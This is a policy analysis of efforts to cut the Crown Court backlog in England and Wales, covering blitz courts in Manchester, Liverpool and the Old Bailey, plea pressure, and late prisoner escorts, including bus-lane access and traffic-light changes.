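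**Holding the trials that are left.** Manchester listed two trials a day in each courtroom, although it expected each trial to last one or two days. This deliberate overlisting works only if most of the cases no longer need a trial, and the court learns this in good time. The Northern Circuit, the barristers' association for the north-west, says in its published guidance for Manchester that guilty pleas often come too close to the trial date for the court to list anything else.

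### What happened to Manchester's 91 cases

| When | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial date | Defendant pleaded guilty | 33 |
| Before the trial date | Prosecution offered no evidence | 16 |
| On the trial date | Case cracked | 24 |
| On the trial date | Trial went ahead | 17 |
| On the trial date | Defendant did not attend | 1 |

The courtrooms were available for about 50 courtroom-days, so the blitz finished around 1.8 cases per courtroom-day. The Crown Court as a whole finishes about one case per sitting day. But this comparison makes the blitz look more productive than it was, because Manchester deliberately chose short cases and the hearings before the trial window also took court time.

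These results combine gains with different causes, the largest being earlier guilty pleas. Many of the 33 defendants would probably have pleaded guilty eventually, so the blitz mainly changed when they did so. Earlier pleas still help the court, because a slot freed months ahead can go to another trial, while one freed on the morning of the trial usually can't. The 49 cases that ended before trial were each estimated to last one to two days, so they had taken up between 49 and 98 courtroom-days in later lists. The real saving was smaller, because courts schedule more trials than they can hear and some of these cases would have ended before their original dates anyway.

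Prosecutors dropped another 16 cases, more than one in six, because they were weak. This reduces the backlog without a trial, but it comes from the prosecution's review rather than the special courtroom, so in principle prosecutors could do the same with every old case. The Bar Council describes a similar pilot at Woolwich Crown Court, where the CPS looks for cases that it thinks can end without a trial about halfway through a wait of some 18 months. The Bar Council called the pilot successful so far but gave no figures. It is also unclear whether the 16 dropped cases are a good result, since some may have been weak from the start and others may have become weak because a witness gave up during the delay.

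There is no evidence that the trials themselves became shorter, and the Bar Council does not say how long they took. Each of the 17 trials needed its own jury, witnesses, speeches and verdict. Lammy spoke of concentrating expertise, which may save a little time when a judge has just explained the law on assault to another jury.

Of the 42 cases that reached their trial date, 40 per cent went ahead, 57 per cent cracked and 2 per cent were ineffective. The national figures for late 2025 were 42, 32 and 26 per cent. So blitz trials were no more likely than ordinary ones to go ahead on the day, but much less likely to need a new date. This may be the most valuable result for witnesses, hardly any of whom had to come back.

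Bringing a case forward does not by itself add capacity. Moving a two-day trial from 2028 to 2026 uses two days now and frees two days later, while someone else waits. The backlog shrinks permanently only if the case ends up taking less court time, or if the blitz uses days when the courtroom would have been empty. The uncapped sitting days of 2026–27 help courts use those empty days if they can find the judges and lawyers.

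Manchester's figures have no comparison group. The simplest test would have been to find 180 suitable cases, bring half of them forward at random and compare how the two halves ended. Without a comparison like that, nobody can say how many of the 33 guilty pleas would have come just as early if the cases had not been brought forward.

In September 2025 the Ministry of Justice answered a parliamentary question on whether it would assess how well such schemes might work in other Crown Courts. Sackman said that listing was a matter for judges and that these interventions, "where appropriate, can be effective short-term measures". She pointed to Leveson's coming second report but did not offer an assessment. When Leveson summarised his recommendations on listing the following February, he asked for a national framework, better scheduling software and more movement of cases between courts, but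 did not mention blitz courts. Lammy's plan for more blitz courts therefore seems to be based more on what judges were already doing than on Leveson's evidence.

### Liverpool, Nottingham and the magistrates' courts

Liverpool has the largest set of results. Its judges had noticed that defendants on bail for simple drugs offences or domestic abuse often pleaded not guilty at every hearing, then changed their plea on the first day of the trial. In June 2023 they started Operation Expedite, which aims to try these cases within 20 weeks. It has no fixed end date, so it is more of a standing fast track than a blitz, but it relies on the same incentive.

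Between June 2023 and October 2025 the court put 563 cases through the scheme. According to Dugan, defendants pleaded guilty at the first Crown Court hearing in 56 per cent of cases and at later hearings before trial in another 20 per cent. A further 6 per cent of defendants pleaded guilty on the first day of trial, and only 15 trials went ahead. That leaves about 15 per cent of cases unaccounted for. Presumably the prosecution dropped some and others were still open.

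Dugan sets the 6 per cent against a national figure of 31 per cent for trials that crack on the first day. But the national figure is a share of the trials that courts list, while Liverpool's is a share of all the cases in the scheme, most of which had ended long before trial. Six per cent of 563 is about 34 cases. Adding the 15 trials gives roughly 49 cases that reached the trial date. About 70 per cent of those ended in a last-minute plea, so late pleas were still common among defendants who held out. Liverpool's achievement was to end all but about one in eleven cases before the trial date.

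The 56 per cent at the first hearing is higher than the 36 per cent that the Director of Public Prosecutions gave for the whole country, but some of the difference must come from Liverpool's selection of the kinds of case in which defendants usually plead guilty in the end.

Liverpool is also an unusually well-run court. The average wait from charge to trial is 206 days there, compared with 321 across England and Wales and 359 in Manchester, where the workload is similar. The scheme is not the only reason for the shorter wait. Dugan reports that the building works, the prison is four miles away, the local lawyers know each other, and the senior judge, Andrew Menary, holds a monthly meeting to sort out practical problems. At about 20 cases a month, Operation Expedite is probably too small to explain a gap of several months in the average wait. Liverpool still has long waits, according to the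 Law Society's *Criminal court delays remain high denying people in Liverpool timely justice* (2026), published a month after Dugan's article.

Nottingham runs a different kind of blitz. BBC News (2026) reported in April that its Crown Court was one of a small number where judges push through dozens of cases a day. Juries could not try cases at that speed, so most of these must be short hearings for pleas, sentences or decisions about what happens next. Such hearings can clear cases that were only waiting for a decision. But it is hard to judge the effect on the backlog from the number of cases heard per day without also knowing how many of them finished.

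The magistrates' courts tried the idea on a larger scale after the pandemic. They had nearly 478,000 outstanding cases at the end of February 2021, according to The Justice Gap's *'Trial blitzes' planned for Magistrates' Courts to clear backlog* (2021). Under the plan for that autumn, the CPS and then a judge in each region would review the cases awaiting trial, and only those still needing a trial would go to a blitz court. Some regions also planned evening or weekend sittings. Without juries, the courts could move much faster. HMCTS's *Local court initiatives making a difference to our recovery* (2021) describes blitzes of one or two weeks, with four or five short trials a day, in extra or underused courtrooms.

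The plan did not reach every area on time. In November 2021 Greater Manchester had still not decided whether to hold a blitz in its magistrates' courts, and was relying on the reviews and discussions between lawyers. The only result HMCTS gave was from the East Midlands, where courts in Leicestershire took over traffic trials from Lincolnshire and Northamptonshire, freeing about 200 hours for more urgent trials in those two counties. The traffic trials still took up time in Leicestershire, so the benefit came from using spare rooms there, and the net saving was less than 200 hours.

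None of these courts' results came with a comparison group. Liverpool's are the most encouraging because of their number and the high share of early pleas, and Manchester's are the most useful because they account for every case. Together they make it likely that closer trial dates bring some guilty pleas forward. They are much weaker evidence that blitz courts let a court finish more cases in a year.

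### Does speed press people to plead guilty?

Measuring a scheme's success by guilty pleas raises the concern that some innocent people will plead guilty too. An innocent defendant may give in when told that the trial is in three weeks, that their usual barrister can't come and that a guilty plea today will keep them out of prison.

This risk was the senior judges' main reason for rejecting Leveson's routine sentence indications in July 2026. At present a judge may give a sentence indication, known as a Goodyear indication, only if the defence asks. The Judiciary of England and Wales also thought them less necessary than before, because sentencing guidelines now let lawyers predict the sentence fairly well. And judges would need all the information about sentence, and time to study it, before every first hearing.

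A blitz court does not require any of this. Its main tool is an early trial date, which an innocent defendant should want. This removes an incentive to delay without penalising defendants for going to trial. In practice the distinction is less clear, because judges in fast-track schemes also talk about the sentence discount for pleading guilty.

Liverpool's judges had instructions to encourage lawyers to make very clear to defendants that an early guilty plea would shorten their sentence. Dugan watched one hearing in which a man with a large quantity of cocaine offered to admit possession but not intent to supply. The judge delayed the case by half an hour so that the man's barrister could explain the benefit of pleading guilty that day. The barrister said that this judge would take a third off the sentence, although the proper reduction at that stage was a quarter. The judge explained the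 pause by saying, "I don't want to rush it". The delay was probably both considerate and a second attempt to get the plea. The man still denied intent to supply and got a trial date in July.

Those who run these schemes have mostly answered the worry by pointing to preparation. When Greater Manchester's judges restarted their system in 2021, they set the first hearing 35 days after the case left the magistrates' court, so that the main evidence could arrive and lawyers could meet their clients. In another Liverpool case that Dugan followed, a 20-year-old changed his plea to guilty only after the prosecution had served its evidence and his barrister had held a long conference with him and his parents. The senior judges declined to test a later first hearing, saying the present timetable was long enough if lawyers did what the rules already require. But the Bar Council's account of late evidence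 and unpaid conferences suggests that lawyers often don't do this.

The Bar Council, which represents barristers, supported more schemes like Manchester's and proposed a temporary sentence discount of up to a third for anyone who pleads guilty before their case reaches trial. It opposed a return to an older early guilty plea scheme because the state would in effect be deciding which defendants ought to plead guilty. That objection could also apply to Manchester's 2026 protocol, under which a judge marks a case as very likely to resolve. The defendant can still have a trial within 16 weeks, but everyone in the courtroom knows what the judge expects.

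The danger is greatest where hearings are very short. Volunteer court observers told the Law Gazette that some hearings lasted only about ten minutes, and that rushing put a just and considered outcome at risk. A courtroom that heard 24 cases in a five-hour day would have about twelve minutes for each. A defendant who is still deciding how to plead needs longer than that, though it may be enough to sentence someone whose lawyers have prepared everything.

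Neither Manchester nor Liverpool has reported the verdicts in the trials that went ahead, or how many defendants later tried to withdraw a guilty plea, so there is no direct measure of how often defendants are pressed too hard to plead guilty. The 16 cases dropped in Manchester suggest that the order of the steps matters. If the judge invites pleas before the prosecutor has reread the file, some defendants may plead guilty in cases the prosecution was about to drop. The magistrates' plan of 2021 put the prosecution's review first, which protects these defendants at no expense to the court.

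## The London blitz courts for assaults on emergency workers

In April 2026 HMCTS set aside two courtrooms at the Old Bailey for trials of people accused of assaulting police officers, paramedics and other emergency workers. It planned to bring forward trials scheduled for as late as 2030. This was the only blitz court in Lammy's February plan with a specified place, starting month and offence, so its results should be the easiest to check, but none had emerged by early December.

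### Two courtrooms and 500 days

One courtroom takes cases from north London and the other from south London. Sackman (2026), in *Courts*, told Parliament on 9 March that the scheme had been allocated 500 sitting days. An even split would give each courtroom 250 days, enough to last until about the end of March 2027 if both sat every working day. The allocation is less than half of one per cent of the sitting days expected across the Crown Court in 2026–27.

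An MP asked how the ministry would stop blitz courts from making everyone else wait longer. In a second answer that day, Sackman said the courts were meant to increase the total number of cases finished, not to divert resources from other cases, and that HMCTS and the judges would monitor waiting times. The courts can avoid diverting resources only if the two courtrooms would otherwise have stood empty, and Sackman did not say that they would have. The Old Bailey tries many of the country's murder and terrorism cases. In a third answer, Sackman said there were no plans for blitz courts in neighbouring Essex.

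Defence lawyers learned the practical details late. LCCSA, the association of London's criminal defence solicitors, told its members about the scheme on Good Friday, 3 April. It understood that firms with cases listed for April would hear early the following week, which left them about three weeks to prepare for a trial on the last day of April and less for any earlier trial. For later months, HMCTS promised to notify firms and barristers' chambers of any case it moved, but LCCSA mentioned no minimum notice period. It advised solicitors to warn their clients that the trial might come early and to raise any problems with the case as soon as possible. Its president was to attend a regular Friday meeting about the scheme, where the defence could raise complaints.

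The government said in *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* that the courts would clear "older cases that have been waiting years". But courts were already listing new cases for trial as late as 2030, so a scheme that prioritises the most distant trial dates could help a defendant charged last winter before one charged in 2022.

### How a shove can reach a jury

A shove, a slap or a spit is normally common assault, a summary offence. The Assaults on Emergency Workers (Offences) Act 2018 made it an either-way offence if the victim is an emergency worker doing their job, such as an officer who is spat at through a cell hatch while checking on a prisoner. The maximum sentence was 12 months in prison until the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 raised it to two years. The London scheme also covers more serious charges if the victim is an emergency worker,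 including wounding or causing grievous bodily harm with intent, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

Sentences for the basic offence can be far below the maximum. The CPS's *Prosecuting those who assault emergency workers* reports a six-week sentence for a drunk driver who repeatedly pushed and slapped an ambulance crew member. The CPS also reported a 46-week sentence in 2024 for a young man who kicked a police officer. Luton Crown Court imposed ten months for each of two assaults on emergency workers, to run at the same time, according to the appeal judgment in *Rex v Kevin Wood* (Lewis, 2025).

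These three cases are not a representative sample, and all three defendants had pleaded guilty, which shortens a sentence. Still, each sentence was within the 12 months that magistrates can already impose. Many cases of this kind probably reach the Crown Court for other reasons, perhaps because the defendant chose a jury or also faces a more serious charge that has to go there.

The first of those reasons may soon disappear. When Norris gave up most judge-only trials in October, the Ministry of Justice announced that the government would keep its plan to give courts the final say over where a case is heard. A defendant charged only with this offence could then no longer insist on a jury. If Parliament also lets magistrates pass sentences of up to 24 months, they could impose the maximum themselves and would have little reason to send such cases to the Crown Court. Few new cases would then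 join those the Old Bailey courtrooms are clearing. That could reduce the number of these Crown Court trials more than the blitz itself, although the magistrates' courts would have to take the work.

### Why ministers started with this offence

One reason was the number of cases. Lammy said London had more than 2,000 cases involving assaults on emergency workers in the previous year, according to New Law Journal's *Fast lanes, J-AI & strategic listing to speed up justice* (2026). That figure may include cases that finished in the magistrates' courts, so the number waiting for a jury could be much smaller.

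The cases also involve similar evidence. The main witnesses are often police officers, who are easier to find than members of the public and can be ordered to attend. Many wear cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for horrific attack on two female officers* describes an attacker who watched the footage, said the officers had "deserved it", and later pleaded guilty. A defence barrister who has seen such footage can advise a client in an afternoon, without guessing how a witness will perform at a trial in two years' time.

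Video can also help the defence. In 33 Bedford Row's *Scott Tuppen Secures Old Bailey Acquittal* (2024), an officer alleged an assault in a police station's custody suite, but neither the CCTV nor the body-worn cameras showed it, and the defendant was acquitted. Defendants still waiting for a jury have also so far refused to plead guilty, so the easiest cases may already have been resolved.

Another reason to expect fewer extra guilty pleas than in earlier blitzes is that these defendants had less to gain from delay. A police officer is less likely than a frightened neighbour to withdraw as a witness during a long wait. The discount for pleading guilty is also small when the sentence is short. A third off 12 weeks is four weeks, which may matter less to the defendant than a conviction for violence.

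Giving evidence over video will not save police witnesses much time in these trials. The Judiciary of England and Wales says that under the Lady Chief Justice's new guidance, officers should ordinarily appear by video link if their evidence is peripheral or unlikely to face much challenge, and their credibility is not central. In these trials the officer is often the alleged victim, and the jury has to decide whether to believe them. Officers who only made the arrest or collected the footage could still appear remotely.

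The government has given two accounts of which cases come next. On 24 February, Lammy's written statement, published by UK Parliament, named drug possession and commercial burglary as examples. On 9 March, Sackman said the ministry would consider sentencing cases, breaches (where someone has broken the terms of an earlier sentence or order) and trials without civilian witnesses. The lists overlap a little, since a drugs trial may have only police witnesses. But sentencing hearings and breaches need no jury, so a courtroom could get through many in a day, as Nottingham's did in BBC News' *Ten cases a day* (2026). If the scheme moves on to those, the number of cases it finishes will rise sharply without any jury trial becoming quicker, so comparing the two phases by that number would be misleading.

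### How many cases fit into 500 days

A rough calculation needs three assumptions. The two courtrooms use all 500 days and hold one trial at a time. A case that ends without a trial, through a guilty plea or because the prosecution drops it, takes a quarter of a day. And whenever that happens, another case is ready to fill the gap. Then:

cases finished = 500 ÷ (share tried × days per trial + share not tried × 0.25)

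If half the cases go to trial and each trial lasts three days, the average case takes 1.625 days, and the scheme finishes about 308 cases. The table gives the other combinations, with each total as a share of the 80,829 cases open in June 2026.

| Average length of a trial | Every case is tried | Half are tried | One in five is tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 250 (0.31%) | 444 (0.55%) | 833 (1.03%) |
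| Three days | 167 (0.21%) | 308 (0.38%) | 625 (0.77%) |
| Five days | 100 (0.12%) | 190 (0.24%) | 417 (0.52%) |

The right-hand column is close to the result of Manchester's blitz, where 17 of 91 cases went to trial. But Manchester chose cases with short trials, while London has chosen cases by offence, including some with long trials. The middle column is probably a safer guess until there are real figures.

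The number of guilty pleas matters more than the length of the trials, and the timing of the pleas matters almost as much as their number. If one case in five goes to a two-day trial, but the other four each collapse on the morning of trial and waste a whole day, the total falls from 833 to 417.

The backlog grew by about 17 cases a day in 2025, so finishing even 833 cases would offset only seven weeks of growth. At its average rate, the Crown Court would finish roughly 500 cases in 500 sitting days anyway. Short sentencing hearings push that average up, but only two of the nine results in the table are higher. Filling a courtroom with jury trials would therefore bring the backlog down quickly only if most of the cases ended without a trial.

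The scheme would also struggle to keep up with new cases. If even half of London's 2,000 cases a year reached the Crown Court, and no other court in London heard any, the two courtrooms would have to finish 1,000 a year to stop the queue for this offence from growing. None of the combinations in the table reaches that number. Still, several hundred defendants, and at least as many emergency workers, could have their cases decided years sooner.

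### Who gets charged, and who is waiting

Two charities objected within days of the announcement, mainly to the choice of offence rather than the speed. Revolving Doors, which works with people who are repeatedly in contact with the criminal justice system, believes that police and prosecutors use the charge against people in a mental health crisis. In its view, people lash out at the officer or paramedic who has come to deal with them, and end up in court when they needed care. A conviction can make their lives less stable and leave them more wary of calling for help.

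Revolving Doors, the charity, tried to find out how often this happens but could not. Officials record the information only under broad offence categories, so outsiders cannot see how many of those charged were mentally ill, or how many cases began with a call to someone in crisis. The charity therefore relies on what it has seen in court and on individual accounts. One woman described a fight with a friend outside a pub when she was about 21. She felt a hand on her shoulder, thought it was the friend, and hit out at a police officer. She apologised at once but was convicted, and she says the record ended her hopes of becoming a social worker. Her account cannot show how common such cases are, and because it is undated, the charge may have come under an older law.

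Revolving Doors also argues that the need for a blitz suggests that the offence is overused. This argument is weaker because cases like these usually go to the back of the queue, so many would be waiting even if prosecutors had made every charging decision correctly.

One Small Thing, a charity concerned with women in the justice system, accepts that courts must clear the old cases but worries that the 2018 Act disproportionately affects women, though its response to the plan gives no figures. A woman may react violently because of domestic abuse, which is often why someone called the police. According to the charity, David Gauke, the former Conservative minister who led the government's Independent Sentencing Review, shared this concern and recommended an investigation into the Act's effects. The charity wanted ministers to bring the investigation forward so that fewer of these cases build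 up.

Long waits for trial also affect the emergency workers who were assaulted. The ambulance crew in the CPS's example had gone to a road collision in south London and were trying to stop the driver from wandering into traffic when he attacked one of them. He pleaded guilty. If he had denied it and chosen a jury trial, the crew member might have had to remember a few seconds of that shift for years before being cross-examined about them. Paramedics and police officers go back to the same work while they wait, and a law that promises them special protection is worth less if the trial is in 2030.

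These victims have a good case for an early trial, but a less obvious one for going ahead of other people. Under the judges' listing rules in force since October, courts are to set priorities by the human impact of delay on everyone involved. A rape complainant who has waited as long will often have the stronger claim, so it matters a great deal whether the two courtrooms would otherwise have gone unused.

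The charities' and emergency workers' aims are compatible. A defendant in mental distress also suffers from a four-year wait, and an early date need not harm them if there is time to get a psychiatric report. It is especially important here that a prosecutor reviews each file first, because the prosecutor can also consider whether prosecuting someone in distress is still in the public interest. LCCSA's notice mentions no such review in London.

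### No results by December 2026

If both courtrooms had sat every working day since Easter, they would have used about 340 of their 500 days by early December, enough to give a fair picture of the results. Yet there was no sign of a count of completed cases, a plea rate or an acquittal rate, or of any announcement that the scheme had moved on to other offences. The judges' July response to Leveson lists what they had done to improve the criminal courts but does not mention blitz courts. The Ministry of Justice's press release on the government's full response in October does not mention them either, although it covers video hearings and case co-ordinators at some length. Ministers tend to publicise good numbers, but the lack of them here does not prove that the scheme failed or stopped.

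National figures can't show the effect of the blitz courts, because two courtrooms are too few to change them noticeably. According to the Ministry of Justice, the shares of cracked and ineffective trials were the same in April to June 2026 as in 2025 as a whole.

One Old Bailey trial in July may have been part of the scheme. *Jury Returns Unanimous Acquittal in 8 Minutes for Black Man* (2026), published by the defence barrister's chambers, Nexus Chambers, describes the trial of a man charged with two counts of assaulting an emergency worker. The place, month and charge all fit, but Nexus does not say whether the court had brought the trial forward. Security guards had punched the man in the head and pinned him down before the police arrived, and he believed the guards were still attacking him when officers took hold of him. A psychologist gave evidence about his post-traumatic stress. The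 prosecution had three police witnesses and footage from four officers' cameras, which the defence played in slow motion. A fourth officer had withdrawn her statement, which shows that police witnesses sometimes drop out.

The jury took eight minutes to acquit him, after a five-day trial and what he said was a four-year wait. If this was a blitz trial, it used one per cent of the scheme's days. The account comes from the defence's own publicity, and one acquittal isn't evidence about the other cases. But it is the kind of case the charities had in mind, and a prosecutor who reviewed the footage carefully beforehand might have dropped it.

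To judge the scheme, HMCTS would need to publish at least the following:

- the number of cases moved into the two courtrooms, with the date of each charge and the original trial date
- how each case ended, and whether any guilty plea came before the day of the trial or on it
- the sitting days used, and the average length of the trials
- the verdicts, and the number of trials that failed because a lawyer was unavailable
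- how long other cases at the Old Bailey waited over the same months, and whether the two courtrooms had been in use before April

Answering the charities' question requires different information, on the defendants' sex and mental health and why the emergency worker was there. HMCTS may not hold all of it, but the police and the CPS could collect it far more easily from the few hundred files in the scheme than from every such case in the country.

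## Getting prisoners to court on time: bus lanes, traffic lights and escort contracts

A Crown Court trial cannot normally start until the defendant is in the dock, so one late prison van can keep a judge, a jury and several barristers waiting. Lammy wanted more councils to let the vans use bus lanes, and Transport for London (TfL) to give them more green lights. Both measures would shorten the drive, but barristers who ask why a prisoner is late are usually given a reason other than traffic.

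### From the prison wing to the dock

The Prisoner Escort and Custody Services (PECS) make about 600,000 prisoner movements a year between police stations, prisons and courts. GEOAmey holds the contract for Wales and the north of England, and Serco the one for the south. HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which runs the prisons, manages both contracts, but the courts lose time when a prisoner is late.

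According to the Ministry of Justice's *PECS expectations for prisons*, the prison must book a journey to court by 9 p.m. the evening before. The contractor finishes its plan by 4 a.m. and sends out vans from 6 a.m. If the prison never received the court's order to produce the prisoner, the plan is already wrong when the vans leave. One defendant missed two days of trial this way. Court cell staff first said he was not on the list, then said he had refused to come. He said nobody had fetched him on the first day, and on the second he was told he was not needed.

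In the morning, prison officers bring prisoners from the wing to the reception area, where the escort crew takes over. The ministry allows 20 minutes per van plus two minutes per prisoner, so a van with four prisoners should leave after 28 minutes. Prisoners going to the Crown Court are supposed to leave first.

Collecting prisoners can take far longer. In the transcript of HMCTS's podcast *From Cell to Court*, a GEOAmey driver described waiting two or three hours for four or five prisoners. When a prison moves someone to a unit for the highest-security prisoners, all movement through the gates stops. The driver's longest wait was nearly four hours, at Strangeways in Manchester, where staff counted the prisoners seven times. The driver said such waits were not the norm. They are the prison's responsibility, and the escort crew can do little about them.

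The contractor plans the route, which may include more than one stop. The Bar Council's *Barristers’ observations on the late delivery of prisoners to court* describes a defendant in a two-day trial whose van went to a different Crown Court first. The trial started an hour late, after he had spent many hours in the van. In another case, the crew turned back because they had left a health and safety booklet at the prison. The defendant, who was on trial for attempted murder, missed the start of the judge's summary of the evidence.

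Prisoners also arrive late because of traffic, which nobody in the system controls. Leveson called congestion "one of the many reasons" for late arrivals, in a passage quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *135 recommendations in second Leveson report*. He thought it a particular problem for Crown Courts because many are in cities.

When the crew reaches the court, it needs a cell for the prisoner. Manchester Magistrates' Court has 46 cells, and on the day HMCTS recorded its podcast the custody manager expected about 50 people. HMCTS provides the cells and the contractor staffs them. At one Midlands court, HMCTS had the cell block painted overnight, and custody staff refused to take any prisoners the next day because of the strong fumes. The refusal affected about ten courtrooms.

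In the last stage, a custody officer walks the defendant from the cell to the dock. Staff in HMCTS's *Behind the scenes the people of PECS* (2025) describe a quiet day as one with around 40 people in custody and 18 courtrooms to serve. According to Leveson, the dock officers also belong to the transport teams, so a late van can delay hearings for defendants who arrived on time. The Bar Council's *Justice doing time* reports that barristers often find too few staff to bring up defendants who are already downstairs. Barristers also need to talk to their clients before the hearing, so a prisoner who arrives five minutes before it starts is effectively late.

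### How 99.8 per cent can be on time

Serco told the Law Gazette that it delivers more than 99.8 per cent of prisoners to court on time, and ministers have given Parliament the same figure for the whole service. But these figures mostly measure how often prisoners were late through the contractor's fault, which is a much narrower measure than how often they were late for any reason.

Delays caused by the prison, the traffic or the prisoner do not count as the contractor's failure, and neither do short ones. According to a parliamentary answer reproduced by Streetguide, a delay is measured from when the court is ready to begin, and penalties apply only if it exceeds 15 minutes.

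The court must also have had nothing else to do. A question to Richards in *Prisoner Escorts* (2026) quoted the contract's definition, under which a delay arises if the court cannot start its planned business on time "and/or it has no other business that can reasonably be rescheduled". Suppose a prisoner due at 10 a.m. arrives at 11.30, and the judge fills the gap with two short sentencing hearings. The contractor can then argue that there was no delay, even though a jury waited for 90 minutes.

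Court staff have to challenge a delay through the Ministry of Justice's Court Exception Reporting Process. If a busy clerk does not file a report, the delay may not appear in the performance figures.

When a failure does count, the contractor pays up to £625 for every 15 minutes of delay in the Crown Court and £375 in the magistrates' courts. A two-hour delay in the Crown Court would cost it roughly £4,400. The ministry will not publish the yearly total in penalties, which it regards as commercially sensitive, but it has published the number of failures.

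| Period | Prisoner journeys to court | Failures or delays counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 299,470 | 484 | 0.16% |
| January to October 2024 | 274,606 | 228 | 0.08% |
| Figure given in mid-2026, probably for about a year | 347,688 | 310 | 0.09% |

The last row comes from The Justice Gap's *Barristers challenge government claims on prisoner escort performance* (2026). The ministry says in the same article that "robust data" support its figures.

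The written standard is now much stricter than the old one. Leveson complained in an earlier review that contractors had to get only 90 per cent of prisoners where they were supposed to go (Gibbs, 2015, *Radical ideas from Leveson*). According to Public Sector Executive, arriving after the court was due to start was not a breach on journeys of more than 45 miles.

### What barristers report

The Bar Council asked barristers to fill in a short form each time a prisoner was late. Between 12 February and 8 June 2026 it received 213 reports, from 69 courts and involving 59 prisons. That rate is equivalent to about 670 a year, more than twice the ministry's 310, even though most barristers probably never used the form. One barrister who did use it said most colleagues would have thought the delay too routine to report.

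| Length of delay | Reports |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes or less | 14 |
| More than 30 minutes but less than an hour | 32 |
| 1 hour | 40 |
| 2 hours | 34 |
| 3 or 4 hours | 38 |
| 5 hours or more | 52 |
| Other, such as an adjournment | 3 |

These reports cannot show how common delays are, as the Bar Council accepts, because barristers with the worst experiences had the most reason to respond. The reports are better evidence of how long a bad delay lasts and what the court hears about its cause. In 67 cases nobody gave the barrister a reason. Other barristers were mostly told that the van had left the prison late or gone somewhere else first, that the prisoner had refused to come, or that the prison had no production order.

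Long trials lose the most time, because the same journey can go wrong every day. In one 60-day murder trial, the defendants arrived early enough for a 10 a.m. start only once or twice, and on most days the court began at 11 or 12. Starting an hour late on 50 of those days would waste ten full days of court time. Such a trial does not appear as "ineffective" in the official statistics, because it went ahead.

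Courts rarely have to postpone a trial altogether because a prisoner has not arrived, but it has become more common. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that the rate of ineffective trials caused by the escort service failing to produce the defendant rose by 151 per cent between 2019 and 2024. The Independent's *Record number of trials adjourned over failure to bring suspects from prison* put the then record at 58 trials. Even if all 58 were in one quarter, that would be about 230 a year, or 3 per cent of the Crown Court's ineffective trials in 2024. There is no published national count of trials that merely start late, which probably account for most of the lost time.

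Delays also harm defendants. One man with severe learning difficulties was supposed to have his barrister and a specialist explain each day of his murder trial to him before it began, but they could not because his van was late almost every day. In *Broken journeys broken system* (2025), a report by the Lay Observers, the official volunteers who inspect court custody, their chair David Whalley wrote that they had raised problems with the treatment of prisoners in transit for many years, and that many had got worse.

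In response to the complaints, HMPPS checked its figures for 15 courts served by Birmingham and Preston prisons, but the results are confidential. It is now comparing individual barristers' reports with its own records. This should resolve more of the dispute than further percentages would, because the escort service logs when each van reached the prison gate, when the prison handed over the prisoner and when the van left. For most late arrivals, officials can already use these logs to work out whether the delay happened at the prison or on the road.

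### How a van gets into a bus lane

Leveson's recommendation 129 was to let prison vans use bus lanes. The Law Society Gazette called it its favourite of the review's 135 recommendations.

A council creates a bus lane by making a traffic regulation order, a local legal document that sets out where the lane runs, when it applies and which vehicles may use it. The order usually allows buses and bicycles, and often taxis. If it does not cover prison vans, the council has to change it. A permanent change can take months, because the council must publish a notice, consult and consider objections. An experimental order, which can last up to 18 months, is quicker because the council can let the vans in first and hear objections during the next six months.

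The council also has to avoid fining the vans. Its cameras read number plates, and it sends a penalty notice to the owner of any vehicle that should not be in the lane. The contractor therefore has to give the council a list of its vans and keep it up to date. A replacement van from another depot may not be on the list, and its driver may stay out of the bus lane rather than risk a fine.

Letting prison vans use bus lanes is not difficult or expensive, and a small number of vans would hardly slow the buses. But a contractor that serves dozens of towns needs each council's consent, and a route may cross several council areas. Four cities already admit the vans. Two of them, Manchester and Salford, are neighbours, so a van can use bus lanes in both on one journey.

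None of the four cities has published a comparison of journey times before and after prison vans were allowed in the bus lanes, so outsiders can't tell how many minutes the lanes save. Prisoners still arrive late there. The Bar Council received seven reports of late arrivals from Manchester's two Crown Courts, five from Nottingham and three from Bristol. These numbers are too small to compare with other cities, and traffic may not have caused any of the 15 delays.

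In February an MP asked which other councils planned to join. Sackman (2026), in *Prisoner Escorts*, named none in her answer on 9 March, saying that the ministry was talking to councils across the country but that the decision was ultimately theirs. By early December there was no public sign of a fifth council opening its bus lanes to prison vans, or of the guidance Lammy had promised.

### Green lights in London

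The London trial covers three routes and about 300 sets of traffic lights. Sackman said the lights would be adjusted to make vans on their way to court "more likely to receive green lights", which is less than Lammy's speech may have led people to expect.

Traffic engineers can change the timings along a road so that a vehicle moving at normal speed meets a run of green lights, which helps everyone else on that road too. Or they can fit equipment that detects a particular vehicle and holds the green for a few more seconds, as London already does for many buses. Sackman spoke of retiming the lights, which sounds more like the first method. Either way, the extra green time comes from side roads and pedestrians waiting to cross, so engineers can give the vans only a little.

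London is a sensible place to try it because the two prisons that barristers named most often, Wandsworth and Belmarsh, are there, as is the court they named most often, the Old Bailey. In March, Sackman described the changes as still to come, and neither TfL nor the ministry appears to have published any results since.

### What six minutes would save

Suppose a trial is due to start at 10 a.m., the defendant is normally ready in the dock area at 9.40, and bus lanes and green lights together take six minutes off the drive. The six minutes is an assumption, since no measured figure is available.

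| What happens that morning | Court time lost without the saving | Court time lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything runs normally | None | None |
| Traffic adds 30 minutes to the drive | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The prison hands the prisoner over 90 minutes late | 70 minutes | 64 minutes |
| No dock officer is free until 10.40 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

The saving helps most in the second row, where traffic caused the delay and the van only just missed its time. On a badly jammed road, a bus lane could save much more than six minutes, and the trial might then start on time. If the van carries defendants for four courtrooms, all four benefit. In the third row, the court still gains six minutes, but a judge who has already waited an hour is unlikely to get much done in that time. In the fourth row, a faster van only makes the defendant wait longer in the cells.

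In the Bar Council's reports, the 210 delays with a stated length add up to about 524 hours, if each is counted at the shortest length the barrister's answer allows. Applying the same assumption and taking six minutes off each delay would save 21 hours, or 4 per cent.

Over a full year, delays at that rate would add up to roughly 330 five-hour court days, and the faster drive would save about 13 of them. Even if the true total were ten times what barristers reported, the saving would be about 130 days, compared with the 113,000 that the Crown Court expected to sit in 2026–27. The estimate could be too high, because judges fill some of the lost time with other cases, or too low, because one late defendant can hold up a trial for several others. Still, bus lanes would save little court time unless the estimate is very far off, and the better argument for using them is that they cost almost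 nothing.

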